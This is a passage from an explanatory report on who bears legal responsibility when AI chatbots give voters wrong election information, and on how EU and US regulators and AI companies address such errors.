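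That reasoning would apply most directly to a county that puts a chatbot on its own election website. A voter who sued OpenAI or Google would have a harder case. Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own policy to a paying customer, who could show how much money he had lost. A general chatbot, often free to use, describes rules that somebody else made, and a lost vote has no obvious monetary value. The voter would also have to show that the answer caused the loss. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but it suggests how judges might think about chatbots.

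Blanchard and colleagues also point to lawyers whom courts have punished for filing invented citations. Judges treated these as failures to verify, not as excusable errors by a tool. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that responsibility seems to depend on how organisations and professionals check AI output, and that a disclaimer gives limited protection. However, voters have no duty to check a deadline comparable to a lawyer's professional duty to check a citation.

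Regulators have mostly asked for transparency. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to make AI-generated content identifiable. A chatbot can meet both requirements and still give the wrong polling place. The European Commission went further in March 2024 with guidelines for managing risk. They recommended that very large platforms and search engines base AI-generated election information on official sources where possible, but did not give voters a right to a correct answer.

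The Dutch data protection authority warned people in October 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election, not to rely on chatbots for advice on whom to vote for, after its tests found the advice unreliable and biased. The New York attorney general's 2024 warning was about deadlines and polling places, which is closer to this report's subject. But both kinds of warning leave voters to check the answers themselves.

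US lawmakers have paid more attention to deliberate deception than to accidental errors. Many states restrict deceptive AI-made images or recordings of candidates, and in March 2026 Senator Mark Warner urged technology companies to prevent deceptive election content. OpenAI supports two federal bills. One would prohibit knowingly distributing deceptive AI content about federal candidates, so it would not cover a chatbot that repeats an old Arizona deadline by mistake. The other would produce voluntary guidelines for election offices on their own use of AI and its risks.

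The companies' rules have a similar gap. Anthropic prohibits using Claude to spread misleading information about voting. In its test of 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. Those scores measure whether the models refuse to help with misuse and assist with legitimate work, so a model could get a perfect score and still give a voter the wrong deadline.
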